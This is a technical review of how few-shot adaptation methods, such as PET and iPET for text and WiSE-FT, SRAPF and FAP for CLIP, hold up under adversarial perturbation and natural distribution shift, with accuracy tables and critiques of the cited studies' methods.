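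Classic fine-tuning adds a new classifier to the model, while prompt-based fine-tuning turns the task into filling in a blank. For example, a review is followed by "It was ___" and the model learns to answer "great" or "terrible". LM-BFF does this with a few labelled examples next to the input. PET combines models trained with four different prompts, and iPET adds several rounds of self-training on unlabelled sentences.

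| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the full training set | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Classic fine-tuning, few examples | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

Nookala and colleagues judge robustness by the relative drop in accuracy under attack and conclude that PET and iPET are more robust than full fine-tuning. But a model can have a small relative drop because its accuracy was low to begin with. Classic few-shot fine-tuning has the smallest drop but the lowest accuracy under attack, and full fine-tuning is still slightly more accurate than iPET on attacked sentences. For a developer with only a few labels, the more useful finding is that PET and iPET were six to seven points more accurate under attack than LM-BFF and only slightly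 less accurate without an attack.

iPET had some extra help, because it used two sets of 64 labelled examples per class as well as 500 unlabelled ones. Doubling the labels doesn't explain its whole advantage. On sentiment, LM-BFF reached 58.8% under attack with 128 examples per class, and iPET reached 65.9%. This agrees with the theory that unlabelled inputs can make up for missing labels, and iPET's added sentences were real ones, not edited or generated copies.

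A few more labeled examples did not reliably make LM-BFF more robust. Between 16 and 64 examples per class, its accuracy on ordinary sentiment sentences rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, but its accuracy under attack fell from 56.5% to 54.1%. Accuracy under attack reached 63.1% with 256 examples per class. The choice of pretrained model made a far bigger difference. With 64 examples per class, BERT-large scored 89.8% on ordinary sentiment sentences and 29.9% under attack, while RoBERTa-large, a model of similar size, scored 93.5% and 58.8%.

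The attacked sentences existed before these models were trained, so an attacker who could query or inspect the model would probably do more damage. Nookala's group cite two studies from 2022 in which prompt-based few-shot methods held up better than full fine-tuning on text that differed naturally, not through attack. The largest model that Nookala's group tested had 355 million parameters. Larger versions of ALBERT did better under attack, but that trend covers only models from 12 to 235 million parameters and can't be safely extended to current language models, which are vastly larger.

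## Benchmarks of natural distribution shift with limited training data

Most of the few-shot augmentation experiments on images and text measured accuracy on test data similar to the training data. A fair comparison of models under natural shift must account for their accuracy on ordinary images, because models that classify those better usually classify shifted images better too.

### Effective and relative robustness

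Among ordinary models tested on the same pair of datasets, ID accuracy often predicts OOD accuracy well. The relation is close to a straight line on a log-odds scale, where an accuracy $x$ becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Fitting this line to a set of standard models gives the OOD accuracy to expect from a model with ID accuracy $x$:

$$\beta(x) = \sigma\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

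Here $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into an accuracy. Effective robustness, $\rho$, is a model's actual OOD accuracy minus the expected one. Relative robustness, $\tau$, is the change in OOD accuracy that a method brings:

$$\rho = A_{\text{OOD}}^{\text{with}} - \beta\big(A_{\text{ID}}^{\text{with}}\big), \qquad \tau = A_{\text{OOD}}^{\text{with}} - A_{\text{OOD}}^{\text{without}}$$

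For ImageNet, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) fits a line relating in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, both in log-odds, with slope $w = 0.825$ and intercept $b = -1.609$. Zero-shot CLIP has an ID accuracy of 67.93%, or 0.751 in log-odds. The line therefore gives $0.825 \times 0.751 - 1.609 = -0.99$, or an expected OOD accuracy of 27.1%. CLIP reached 57.37%, so its effective robustness, the difference between its actual and expected OOD accuracy, is about 30 points.

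Taori and colleagues count a method as improving robustness only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive. Zero-shot CLIP fails this test on wildlife photographs, where its ID accuracy was 9.67% and its OOD accuracy 16.82%. On the curve, that ID accuracy corresponds to an OOD accuracy of only 8.4%, so CLIP has 8.5 points of effective robustness. But a model trained on the full dataset reached 39.98% on the same OOD images, so CLIP's relative robustness is −23 points and it is a poor choice for this task.

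Relative robustness can mislead in the other direction. Fine-tuning a different model on 25,931 of the wildlife photographs raised its OOD accuracy by 6.2 points, yet its effective robustness was −1.0. The model had become better at recognising animals in general, and its accuracy on new cameras rose about as much as that improvement would predict. The 6.2-point gain is still useful, but it is not evidence that the method protects against shift.

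### From full datasets down to a few thousand images

Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether methods that improve robustness with full training sets still do so with much smaller ones.

| Dataset | Task | Images in the three low-shot settings | Full training set | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 1,000; 5,000; about 13,000 | 1.28 million | Five companion test sets |
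| iWildCam | 182 animal species | 1,370; 12,973; 25,931 | 129,809 | Other camera locations |
| Camelyon | Tumour or no tumour in a tissue image | 3,000; 15,000; 30,000 | 302,436 | Another hospital |

The five ImageNet test sets are ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -R and -A, plus ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The ImageNet settings have 1, 5 or about 13 images per class and would count as few-shot, while the others are only low-shot. The smallest Camelyon set has 1,500 images per class, and the smallest iWildCam set has from 1 to 480 images per species.

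The reference model was MSN, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. In the low-shot settings, Singh and colleagues kept it frozen and trained only a classifier on top. They then tried several published robustness methods on both MSN and CLIP, including the head-first fine-tuning that Kumar and colleagues proposed to limit feature distortion.

WiSE-FT averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning:

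$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

For CLIP, $\theta_0$ is the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ averages the two, in the hope that the resulting model keeps some of CLIP's breadth along with what it learned about the task during fine-tuning.

Model Soups also averages weights, but across several fine-tuned models. Singh and colleagues trained nine, each with randomly chosen settings for learning rate, training length, label smoothing, mixup and RandAugment. They added a model to the average only if doing so improved in-distribution accuracy. This part of the study bears most directly on data augmentation, but so many settings vary at once that the effect of augmentation is hard to isolate.

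### Gains that depend on the amount of data

On ImageNet, all the methods applied to CLIP had positive effective and relative robustness at every data size. WiSE-FT did best, beating MSN's OOD accuracy by 39.2, 34.0 and 32.8 points in the three low-shot settings, while zero-shot CLIP beat MSN by 38.7, 33.2 and 31.8 points. Nearly all of the advantage came from starting with CLIP, and the labelled images added a point or less. With the full training set, WiSE-FT's lead over zero-shot CLIP grew, as it beat MSN by 16.4 points and zero-shot CLIP beat MSN by 10.8.

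The methods were less dependable when applied to MSN, and results at one data size poorly predicted results at another. On ImageNet, Model Soups added 4.4 to 5.3 points of OOD accuracy in the low-shot settings but lost 10.6 points with the full training set. On Camelyon, by contrast, head-first fine-tuning, WiSE-FT and Model Soups added 7.5, 12.7 and 11.7 points with all the data, but each lost between two and three points with 15,000 images.

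The next two tables give OOD accuracy on iWildCam and Camelyon. The CLIP figures are means of two runs.

| iWildCam, new cameras | 1,370 images | 12,973 | 25,931 | All 129,809 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, reference | 14.22% | 21.26% | 23.46% | 39.98% |
| CLIP, head-first fine-tuning | 19.88% | 23.93% | 29.78% | 33.89% |
| CLIP, Model Soups | 16.84% | 22.65% | 25.09% | 35.14% |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 22.89% | 31.57% | 35.44% | 44.92% |

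| Camelyon, new hospital | 3,000 images | 15,000 | 30,000 | All 302,436 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, reference | 79.10% | 78.96% | 77.38% | 80.09% |
| CLIP, head-first fine-tuning | 80.80% | 76.78% | 71.03% | 87.71% |
| CLIP, Model Soups | 76.18% | 78.71% | 81.03% | 89.58% |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 88.91% | 86.83% | 87.78% | 94.41% |

On Camelyon, Model Soups with CLIP fell below the reference with 3,000 images and slightly below it with 15,000. This shows that a recipe with strong full-data results may not work on a smaller set. It is weak evidence against mixup and RandAugment, because the comparison also replaces MSN with CLIP, and the shortfall at 15,000 images is smaller than the spread between two runs.

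Head-first fine-tuning of the same CLIP backbone is a somewhat better comparison. On ImageNet, Model Soups had higher OOD accuracy in all three low-shot settings, by 0.6 to 2.8 points. On iWildCam it was worse in all three, by 1.3 to 4.7 points, and better only with the full dataset. On Camelyon it was 4.6 points worse with 3,000 images and 10 points better with 30,000. These results don't show a consistent effect of the recipe's augmentations on accuracy under natural shift. Singh and colleagues leave separate tests of the augmentations and loss functions to future work.

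The MSN baseline also changes between columns. With the full iWildCam and Camelyon datasets, all of MSN was fine-tuned instead of only a classifier, which makes it harder to beat. This probably partly explains why head-first fine-tuning of CLIP beat MSN with little iWildCam data but lost to it with the full dataset.

More labelled images didn't always help on Camelyon. A classifier on DINO, another model pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, reached 86.41% at the new hospital after training on 3,000 images but 82.69% after training on 30,000. The extra images came from the same hospitals as the first ones, so the classifier may have learned more from them about how those hospitals prepare their slides than about tumours.

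### What WiSE-FT did on each dataset

WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that improved robustness on all three datasets at every data size. It was also the only one whose results on all three passed a mild significance test, which required OOD accuracy at least one standard deviation above the fitted curve as well as above the reference. But the WiSE-FT result on Camelyon involves no averaging. Singh and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0, 0.5 and 1, and ID accuracy was highest at 1, which is the fine-tuned model.

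Averaging in zero-shot CLIP's weights would have greatly reduced accuracy on the tumour task. In the low-shot settings, mean OOD accuracy was 87.71% with $\alpha = 1$ and 59.98% with $\alpha = 0.5$. Zero-shot CLIP scores 51.55% on this two-class task, which is about chance, so mixing in its weights mostly diluted a good model with one that could not recognise tumours. Zero-shot CLIP was also poor on iWildCam, at 16.82%, but this was well above the 0.5% or so expected from guessing among 182 species, so its weights contained some useful information for that task.

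WiSE-FT's uniform success is therefore partly a matter of labelling, since on Camelyon it was plain fine-tuning of CLIP that worked. Plain fine-tuning beat head-first fine-tuning of the same network by 8 to 17 points in the low-shot settings. One difference between the two is the starting classifier. Plain fine-tuning began with CLIP's text vectors for the two classes, whereas head-first fine-tuning trained a new classifier from random weights. The same difference exists on iWildCam, so some of WiSE-FT's lead there may also come from the starting classifier. Singh and colleagues report no $\alpha = 1$ result for iWildCam that could settle this.

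In a cleaner test of averaging, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features using 16 ImageNet images per class, then averaged its weights equally with those of the zero-shot classifier. Averaging raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy from 60.29% to 60.73% but lowered in-distribution (ID) accuracy from 73.74% to 71.97%. With four images per class, it raised OOD accuracy by 0.65 points and lowered ID accuracy by 0.62 points.

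Two runs per method are few for results this variable. For CLIP with head-first fine-tuning on 3,000 Camelyon images, ID accuracy differed little between runs, but OOD accuracy was roughly 74% in one and 87% in the other. A developer who checked only ID accuracy could not have told which run was better. Singh and colleagues also used large labelled validation sets to choose settings. Camelyon's had 33,560 images, eleven times as many as the smallest training set.

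### Keeping what CLIP knows about class names

The starting classifier matters a lot on ImageNet as well. Singh and colleagues froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a classifier on 1, 5 or about 13 images per class. Averaged over the three sizes, its OOD accuracy was 27.50%, compared with 57.37% for zero-shot CLIP, and its ID accuracy was 50.80%, compared with 67.93%. On this evidence, a developer would do better to use zero-shot CLIP than to train a classifier this way.

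Wang and colleagues got almost the opposite result with a linear classifier on a CLIP model of the same size. With only four images per class, it scored 71.44% on ordinary images and 59.55% on shifted ones, above zero-shot CLIP on both. Their test average leaves out ObjectNet and their training settings were different, but that can hardly account for a gap of some thirty points. The likelier reason is that their classifier started from the text vectors for the class names, averaged over 80 phrasings, while Singh's had to learn each class from a few photographs without information from the text encoder.

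Starting the classifier from text vectors may also explain why full fine-tuning did so little harm under shift in the study by Wang and colleagues. The classifier's larger learning rate can't be the whole reason, because OOD accuracy was practically unchanged (61.26% instead of 61.29%) when the backbone and the classifier had the same tiny rate. A classifier that starts close to the right answer requires little change to the features, so the text vectors and the very small steps could together have protected the features in both cases.

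Methods with similar in-distribution accuracy can differ under distribution shift. With 16 training images per class, FLYP, which fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with its original contrastive loss, reached 74.33% accuracy on in-distribution images, practically the same as tuning the last four blocks of the image encoder. On shifted images, FLYP reached 58.24%, three percentage points below tuning those four blocks.

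### Retrieved images with 16 examples per class

Wang and colleagues tested two additions to the four-block version. One adds more real images, and the other perturbs the features of the existing images.

| 16 images per class | ID | OOD average | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last four blocks | 74.29% | 61.21% | 66.66% | 49.66% | 50.99% | 77.54% |
| With retrieved images | 73.46% | 63.54% | 67.05% | 53.96% | 51.16% | 80.99% |
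| With perturbed features | 74.87% | 61.83% | 67.24% | 50.29% | 50.49% | 79.31% |
| Both, in separate stages | 76.44% | 64.38% | 69.20% | 54.78% | 52.19% | 81.33% |

Retrieval augmentation searches a large public collection for images that seem to belong to the task. OpenAI has not released CLIP's pretraining data, so Wang and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web. They looked for captions containing each class name and kept the images whose captions matched best, up to 500 per class. This produced 471,876 images, about thirty for every labelled image.

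Nobody checked the labels of the retrieved images. A search for "lemon" also returned a lemon-coloured umbrella, and common classes had far more matches than rare ones. Even so, OOD accuracy rose by 2.3 points, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.8 points. The gain was almost entirely on sketches (4.3 points) and on art and cartoons (3.5 points), with less than half a point on each of the other two test sets. Retrieval added drawings, which are common on the web but not in ImageNet's training set, and this variety helps on those two tests. Some retrieved images could also be near copies of test images, since both came from the web, and that would inflate the gain.

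Retrieval depends on the web having suitable images. Wang and colleagues warn that it may not work for specialised tasks whose images look unlike those in public collections. These would include many of the tasks where labels are scarcest.

### Perturbed features

The other addition is adversarial training on features instead of pixels. For each training image, ten steps of PGD change the feature vector by at most 0.01 in each coordinate. The model then trains on the original and the perturbed features with equal weight. Wang and colleagues did not test the resulting model against an attacker.

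Accuracy rose by 0.58 points on ordinary images and 0.62 on shifted ones. Over three runs with different training images, the gains averaged 0.40 and 0.54 points, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.18, so the effect seems real but small. Accuracy also rose with four and eight images per class, though with four the gain on shifted images was only 0.28 points. ImageNet-A was the only test set where accuracy fell, by half a point at 16 images per class.

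According to the paper's abstract, perturbation boosts ID accuracy "while slightly sacrificing" OOD accuracy. In the detailed results, however, OOD accuracy rises at every number of examples, and elsewhere the text claims that both improve. The detailed results are more reliable because they include the repeated runs.

The original features have to stay in the training mix. In a version that tuned only the last two blocks, adding perturbed features at equal weight raised OOD accuracy from 61.28% to 62.00% and barely changed ID accuracy. Training on the perturbed features alone raised OOD accuracy only to 61.40% and lowered ID accuracy by 0.27 points.

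Wang and colleagues suspect that the method could work better if the perturbations were more varied. When they plotted features from ten classes, the perturbed ones had mostly moved towards the origin, where all features are zero. PGD might push them there because the classifier multiplies the features by weights to get a score for each class, so shrinking the features shrinks all the scores and makes the model less certain. If two classes have scores of 4 and 2, for example, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Halving the features reduces the scores to 2 and 1 and the probability to 73%. Shrinking the features raises the loss for nearly any correctly classified image, so PGD can keep finding much the same weakness, and the model learns little about which classes it confuses.

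The plot is weak evidence because t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two, doesn't preserve positions or distances faithfully. A direct measurement of feature lengths before and after would be more convincing. But the proposed remedy, steering perturbations towards particular classes, is consistent with Yu and colleagues' results. When they altered image patches, targeting easily confused classes gave higher clean accuracy than only pushing away from the correct class.

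### Why the order of training mattered

Retrieval mostly helped on shifted images and perturbation helped a little on both in-distribution (ID) and shifted images, so it was natural to combine them. Wang and colleagues summed the losses on labelled, retrieved and perturbed images, and perturbed the retrieved images as well as the labelled ones. ID accuracy was 73.55%, barely higher than with retrieval alone, so the gain from perturbation almost disappeared. Training for ten epochs took 20.1 hours, compared with 3.5 for retrieval alone.

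They attribute the failure to noise and imbalance in the retrieved images. When the umbrella is labelled "lemon", the attack moves its features further from the lemon class, and training then pulls them back towards it. Training therefore focuses most on mislabelled examples. This explanation is reasonable, but they could have tested it with a joint run that perturbed only the labelled images, which their comparison doesn't include.

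SRAPF uses retrieved images and perturbation in separate stages. The first stage trains on labelled and retrieved images without perturbation. The second drops the retrieved images and trains on the labelled ones with perturbed features. This gave the best combination in the study. With only four images per class, SRAPF still scored 74.56% and 63.84%, higher than ordinary partial fine-tuning with 16.

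Adversarial perturbation deserves only a small share of the credit, as a run without it in the second stage makes clear.

| Stage of training | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fine-tuning, labelled images only | 74.29% | 61.21% |
| First stage: labelled and retrieved images | 73.46% | 63.54% |
| Second stage without perturbation | 75.82% | 64.16% |
| Second stage with perturbation | 76.44% | 64.38% |

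Of the 3.17 points gained on shifted images, retrieval contributed 2.33, a second training stage on clean labels 0.62, and perturbation 0.22. Perturbation contributed more on in-distribution (ID) images, with 0.62 of the 2.15 points gained. The second stage also corrected the problems caused by joint training. When it started from the joint model instead, ID accuracy reached 76.50%, practically the same as SRAPF's, so the main drawback of combining everything at once was the extra computing time.

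These results come from one CLIP model on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to report in-distribution accuracy and apparently also to choose settings and when to stop training, which could slightly inflate that accuracy. The larger differences on shifted images far exceed the variation between runs.

### Newer tests of few-shot adaptation under shift

The ImageNet companion sets remain the usual test for this kind of work. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning* and a 2026 paper on adapting CLIP during testing both use the same four sets as Wang and colleagues.

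The full comparison in *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes methods that use no labelled examples and adjust CLIP to the unlabelled test images as they arrive. One of them, TPT, applies augmentation at test time rather than during training: it makes many random crops of each test image and tunes the prompt until CLIP's predictions for the crops agree. It raised average OOD accuracy from 57.20% to 60.81%. Another, TDA, stores features from earlier test images. It reached 63.89%, within half a point of SRAPF, but its ID accuracy of 69.51% was about seven points lower than SRAPF's. Having 16 labels per class may therefore add little for a developer who cares only about shifted images and can process them in a stream.

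*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs the four ImageNet sets with ten other datasets, including aircraft, textures and satellite images. Each of the ten has its own classes, so they test how well a method carries over to a new task. *OODBench* (2026) separates covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but look different, from semantic shift, where the test classes never appeared in training. The studies by Singh and Wang and their colleagues concern only covariate shift.

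In *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift*, Brahma and Biswas (2025) study tasks far from CLIP's pretraining data. They argue that earlier tests of this kind were too easy because the model had to choose among only a few classes at a time. They test all classes at once and learn several prompts per class to cover images of the same class that look very different.

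*Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (2026) tested Tip-Adapter with one labelled image per class and a smaller CLIP model, which gives an idea of how much a single label can help on such tasks. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the labelled images and compares new images with them.

| Task | Zero-shot CLIP | Tip-Adapter, one image per class |
|---|---|---|
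| Retinal scans | 12.29 | 32.93 |
| Semiconductor wafer maps | 13.49 | 36.75 |
| Factory products with defects, average | 22.6 | 38.1 |
| Pokémon | 42.54 | 36.11 |

Labels helped most where CLIP performed worst without them, and its score fell on Pokémon, which it already recognised fairly well. The labelled examples in these tests come from the unfamiliar domain itself, so the tests measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar task from little data. This is easier in one respect than Singh's setting, where the developer never sees an image from the new hospital.

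### Pretraining sets the starting point

The choice of backbone often mattered as much as the choice of method. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on several frozen models of the same size and averaged OOD accuracy over the low-shot settings.

| Pretraining | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, about 400 million captioned images | 19.10% | 77.30% |
| Labelled ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet | 16.90% | 81.07% |
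| Labelled ImageNet | 18.57% | 83.24% |
| MSN, ImageNet without labels | 19.65% | 78.84% |
| DINO, ImageNet without labels | 19.82% | 84.33% |

DINO was pretrained on roughly 1/300 as many images as CLIP, yet it scored seven points higher on Camelyon, which tests models on tissue from a new hospital. On iWildCam, the two were less than a point apart. CLIP's large lead on the ImageNet test sets evidently doesn't extend to images that are rare on the web. Data alone can't explain its lead over other models either, because a CLIP model with an older network, ResNet-50, scored only 64.42% on Camelyon.

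*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models pretrained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would help about as much as making the model ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, also beat others trained on much larger but less carefully selected ones.

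The "attacks" in that study included random noise, masks, corruptions and the art and cartoons of ImageNet-R, so the figures measure robustness to a mix of corruption and natural shift more than resistance to a determined attacker. They also measure the models only before adaptation. Singh's results show that adapting CLIP with a poorly initialised classifier and a few thousand labelled images can lose half of the OOD accuracy that pretraining provided.

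## Adversarial training with a few images per class

Wang and colleagues perturbed features to improve accuracy under natural shift. Adversarial training on pixels aims to improve robust accuracy instead. Zhou and colleagues, who published the few-shot adversarial prompt method FAP in 2024, let an attacker change each pixel value by 1/255, about one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Without adversarial training, CLIP's average accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 61.91% to 4.26% under this attack.

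### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training was known to overfit before anyone applied it to CLIP. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks on full datasets and found that robust accuracy on the test set peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then fell, even as the loss on attacked training images kept improving. They call this robust overfitting. Long runs rarely do such damage in ordinary training, so developers often train for as long as they can.

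The table shows robust accuracy at its best point and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Attack limit per pixel value | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures are slightly optimistic, because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Even so, stopping early helped about as much as using a better algorithm. Plain PGD training, stopped early, reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 56.6% for TRADES, a newer method that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

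Rice and colleagues found that mixup and cutout, which masks a random section of each image, reduced robust overfitting to varying degrees, but neither did better at full training length than stopping early. Other remedies, such as penalties on large weights, added little when combined with early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting and reached lower peak robustness, and changing the network size didn't prevent overfitting.

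Augmentation with unlabelled images, the approach that Carmon and colleagues used, was the exception. Robust accuracy varied greatly from epoch to epoch, but at some epochs it was higher than with early stopping alone. This agrees with the theory, in which additional inputs can make up for missing labels. Cutout and mixup, by contrast, only mask or blend images already in the training set.

Early stopping is harder with few examples. A developer with ten classes and 16 images per class might hold out four per class, or 40 in all. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error on 40 images is about eight points, as large as the drop on CIFAR-10. Comparing checkpoints on the same 40 images removes some of that noise, but not enough to identify the best checkpoint reliably. Few-shot methods therefore tend to train briefly or borrow a larger validation set. Rice and colleagues trained every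 weight, so their results don't show how large the drop is when most weights stay frozen.

### AdvVP and the TeCoA loss

AdvVP, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, freezes CLIP and trains a visual prompt. The prompt consists of extra vectors that enter the image encoder alongside the image patches, plus a border of trainable pixels around the picture. Training uses the text-image contrastive adversarial loss, TeCoA for short:

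$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log p_y(\tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked image and $p_y$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the correct class, using a handwritten caption for each class. The attacker changes the pixels to raise this loss, and training changes the prompt to lower it. This is ordinary adversarial training with the caption vectors as a fixed classifier. Because anyone can write a caption for a new class, a prompt trained on ImageNet also works on other datasets without further training.

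Zhou and colleagues compared AdvVP with their own method by training both on ImageNet and averaging accuracy over other datasets, with an attack limit of 1/255. The training times are for one graphics card.

| Method | ImageNet images | Trainable numbers | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | All | 0.24 million | 49.9 days | 46.58% | 25.21% |
| AdvVP | 16 per class | 0.07 million | 0.65 days | 41.96% | 12.97% |
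| FAP | 16 per class | 0.42 million | 0.71 days | 48.18% | 25.06% |
| FAP | 32 per class | 0.43 million | 1.43 days | 49.93% | 25.39% |

AdvVP's robust accuracy halved when the training set shrank to an eightieth of its size. But its prompt also shrank, from 200 vectors and a 40-pixel border to five vectors and a 30-pixel border, so the smaller training set may not explain the whole drop.

FAP matched the full version of AdvVP in one seventieth of the training time, but it had six times as many trainable parameters as the AdvVP version trained on the same images. With 1,000 classes, 16 images per class is still 16,000 images. FAP also lowered clean accuracy, which averages about 62% on these datasets for CLIP without further training. The worst case was satellite images, where clean accuracy fell from 45.20% to 15.30%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

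### What each part of FAP's loss does

AdvVP's captions stay fixed during training. Zhou and colleagues argue that such captions describe an image's content but contain nothing that helps against attacks. FAP therefore trains prompts for both encoders, with two vectors in each of the first nine blocks. It learns the image vectors directly and computes the text vectors from them with a trained linear projection. A single projection from CLIP's image width to its text width takes 393,216 weights, so it probably accounts for most of FAP's 0.42 million weights.

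The loss for an image $x$ and its attacked version $\tilde{x}$ is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \,\big[\cos(f(x), f(\tilde{x})) + 1\big]\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $f$ gives the image features and $p$ gives the probabilities of all the classes. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial part.

The natural term, $-\log p_y(x)$, is the ordinary loss on the clean image. Zhou and colleagues added it because TeCoA training sometimes failed on small samples. With eight images per class from a texture dataset, the TeCoA loss stopped falling almost at once on one sample but fell normally on others. They suspected that the prompted model had not yet learned to classify the clean images. Robust accuracy improved substantially when they trained the prompt first on that sample's clean images and then on attacked versions of them. FAP's loss avoided the failure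 without a separate stage of clean training.

The consistency term, KL, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities for the clean and the attacked image. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ. FAP takes this design from TRADES. The term doesn't involve the label, so it penalises the model for changing its answer, while the model learns the correct class from the natural term. During training, the attacker changes the pixels to increase this divergence.

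The similarity factor, in square brackets, is near 2 when the clean and attacked images have nearly identical features and near 0 when their features point in opposite directions. Lowering it pushes the two sets of features apart, which is an odd goal when training a robust model. Zhou and colleagues included it because training can otherwise shrink the consistency term by finding prompts for which the attack barely moves the features, which does nothing to improve resistance to stronger attacks. Their evidence is a plot of image features from a single class, where some attacked images lay close to clean ones without the factor but were separate with it.

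They also tested different combinations of terms. The figures are averages over the 11 datasets, after training on half of each dataset's classes with 16 images per class.

| Loss | Clean, trained classes | Robust, trained classes | Clean, new classes | Robust, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA alone | 57.96% | 30.10% | 43.73% | 19.01% |
| Natural term and TeCoA | 48.18% | 26.57% | 36.52% | 16.41% |
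| Natural term and KL | 71.20% | 37.70% | 49.52% | 21.18% |
| Natural term, KL and similarity factor | 70.60% | 39.15% | 51.79% | 23.65% |

Adding the natural term to TeCoA made every result worse, so learning from clean images is not enough to fix TeCoA. The large gain came from combining the natural term with KL instead of TeCoA.

The similarity factor raised robust accuracy on trained classes by another 1.45 points. This gain may come from a higher weight on KL, which the factor nearly doubles when features are similar, rather than from the geometric argument. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 1.5 in the full loss increased the same accuracy by 2.84 points. However, the similarity factor also improved clean accuracy on new classes, which a higher $\lambda$ tended to reduce. A fair test would tune $\lambda$ separately with and without the factor.

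Most of the benefit of FAP's loss comes from preventing failures. AdvMaPLe, another adversarial prompt method, uses prompts of the same size as FAP's but trains them with the TeCoA loss. In the main version of this test, which averages three runs, FAP's robust accuracy on trained classes was 38.05% and AdvMaPLe's was 30.69%. Three datasets account for about 90% of that difference. FAP led by 36 points on satellite images, 20 on textures and 17 on pets, and AdvMaPLe's results on all three varied greatly between runs. On the other eight datasets, FAP's average lead was just under one point.

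### From one image per class to sixteen

Zhou and colleagues also trained and tested on the same classes. They used CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into larger patches than ViT-B/16, and trained for ten epochs. They used two-step PGD attacks in training and 100-step PGD attacks in testing. The table gives averages over all 11 datasets. AdvTP trains only a text prompt, and AdvVLP trains image and text prompts without linking them. Both use TeCoA.

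| | 1 image per class | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTP, robust accuracy | 3.75% | 4.33% | 4.55% | 5.71% | 6.42% |
| AdvVP, robust accuracy | 14.04% | 13.20% | 13.08% | 13.77% | 14.28% |
| AdvVLP, robust accuracy | 9.01% | 14.18% | 18.80% | 26.62% | 30.84% |
| AdvMaPLe, robust accuracy | 8.58% | 12.36% | 18.07% | 25.78% | 32.98% |
| FAP, robust accuracy | 7.88% | 14.05% | 19.59% | 29.51% | 34.61% |
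| FAP, clean accuracy | 35.42% | 48.17% | 53.38% | 62.17% | 65.32% |

With 16 images per class, FAP raised CLIP's robust accuracy from about 4% to 35% and slightly improved its clean accuracy, so adversarial training can work with few examples. With one image per class, FAP gained less than four points of robust accuracy over untrained CLIP and lost 26 points of clean accuracy. It was also less robust than AdvVP, AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe. A developer with only one or two images per class would give up a lot of clean accuracy for very little protection. FAP's clean accuracy did not recover to that of untrained CLIP until it had eight images per class.

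The text-only prompt barely helped at any size, as one would expect of a method that leaves the image features unchanged.

AdvVP's training failed on several datasets, which makes it look as if the method can't make use of more images. With 16 images per class, its clean accuracy was about chance, at 1.07% on 101 kinds of food and 0.97% on 101 human actions. Zhou and colleagues kept the settings from AdvVP's original paper, including a learning rate of 40, and these may not suit a small training set. On datasets where AdvVP did train, FAP still led by a wide margin, for example 67.33% to 52.60% on everyday objects.

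Comparing FAP with AdvMaPLe is fairer. At 16 images per class, AdvMaPLe was 18.7 points more robust than AdvVP, and FAP was 1.6 points more robust than AdvMaPLe. In this test, training deep prompts in both encoders improved robustness far more than the new loss did.

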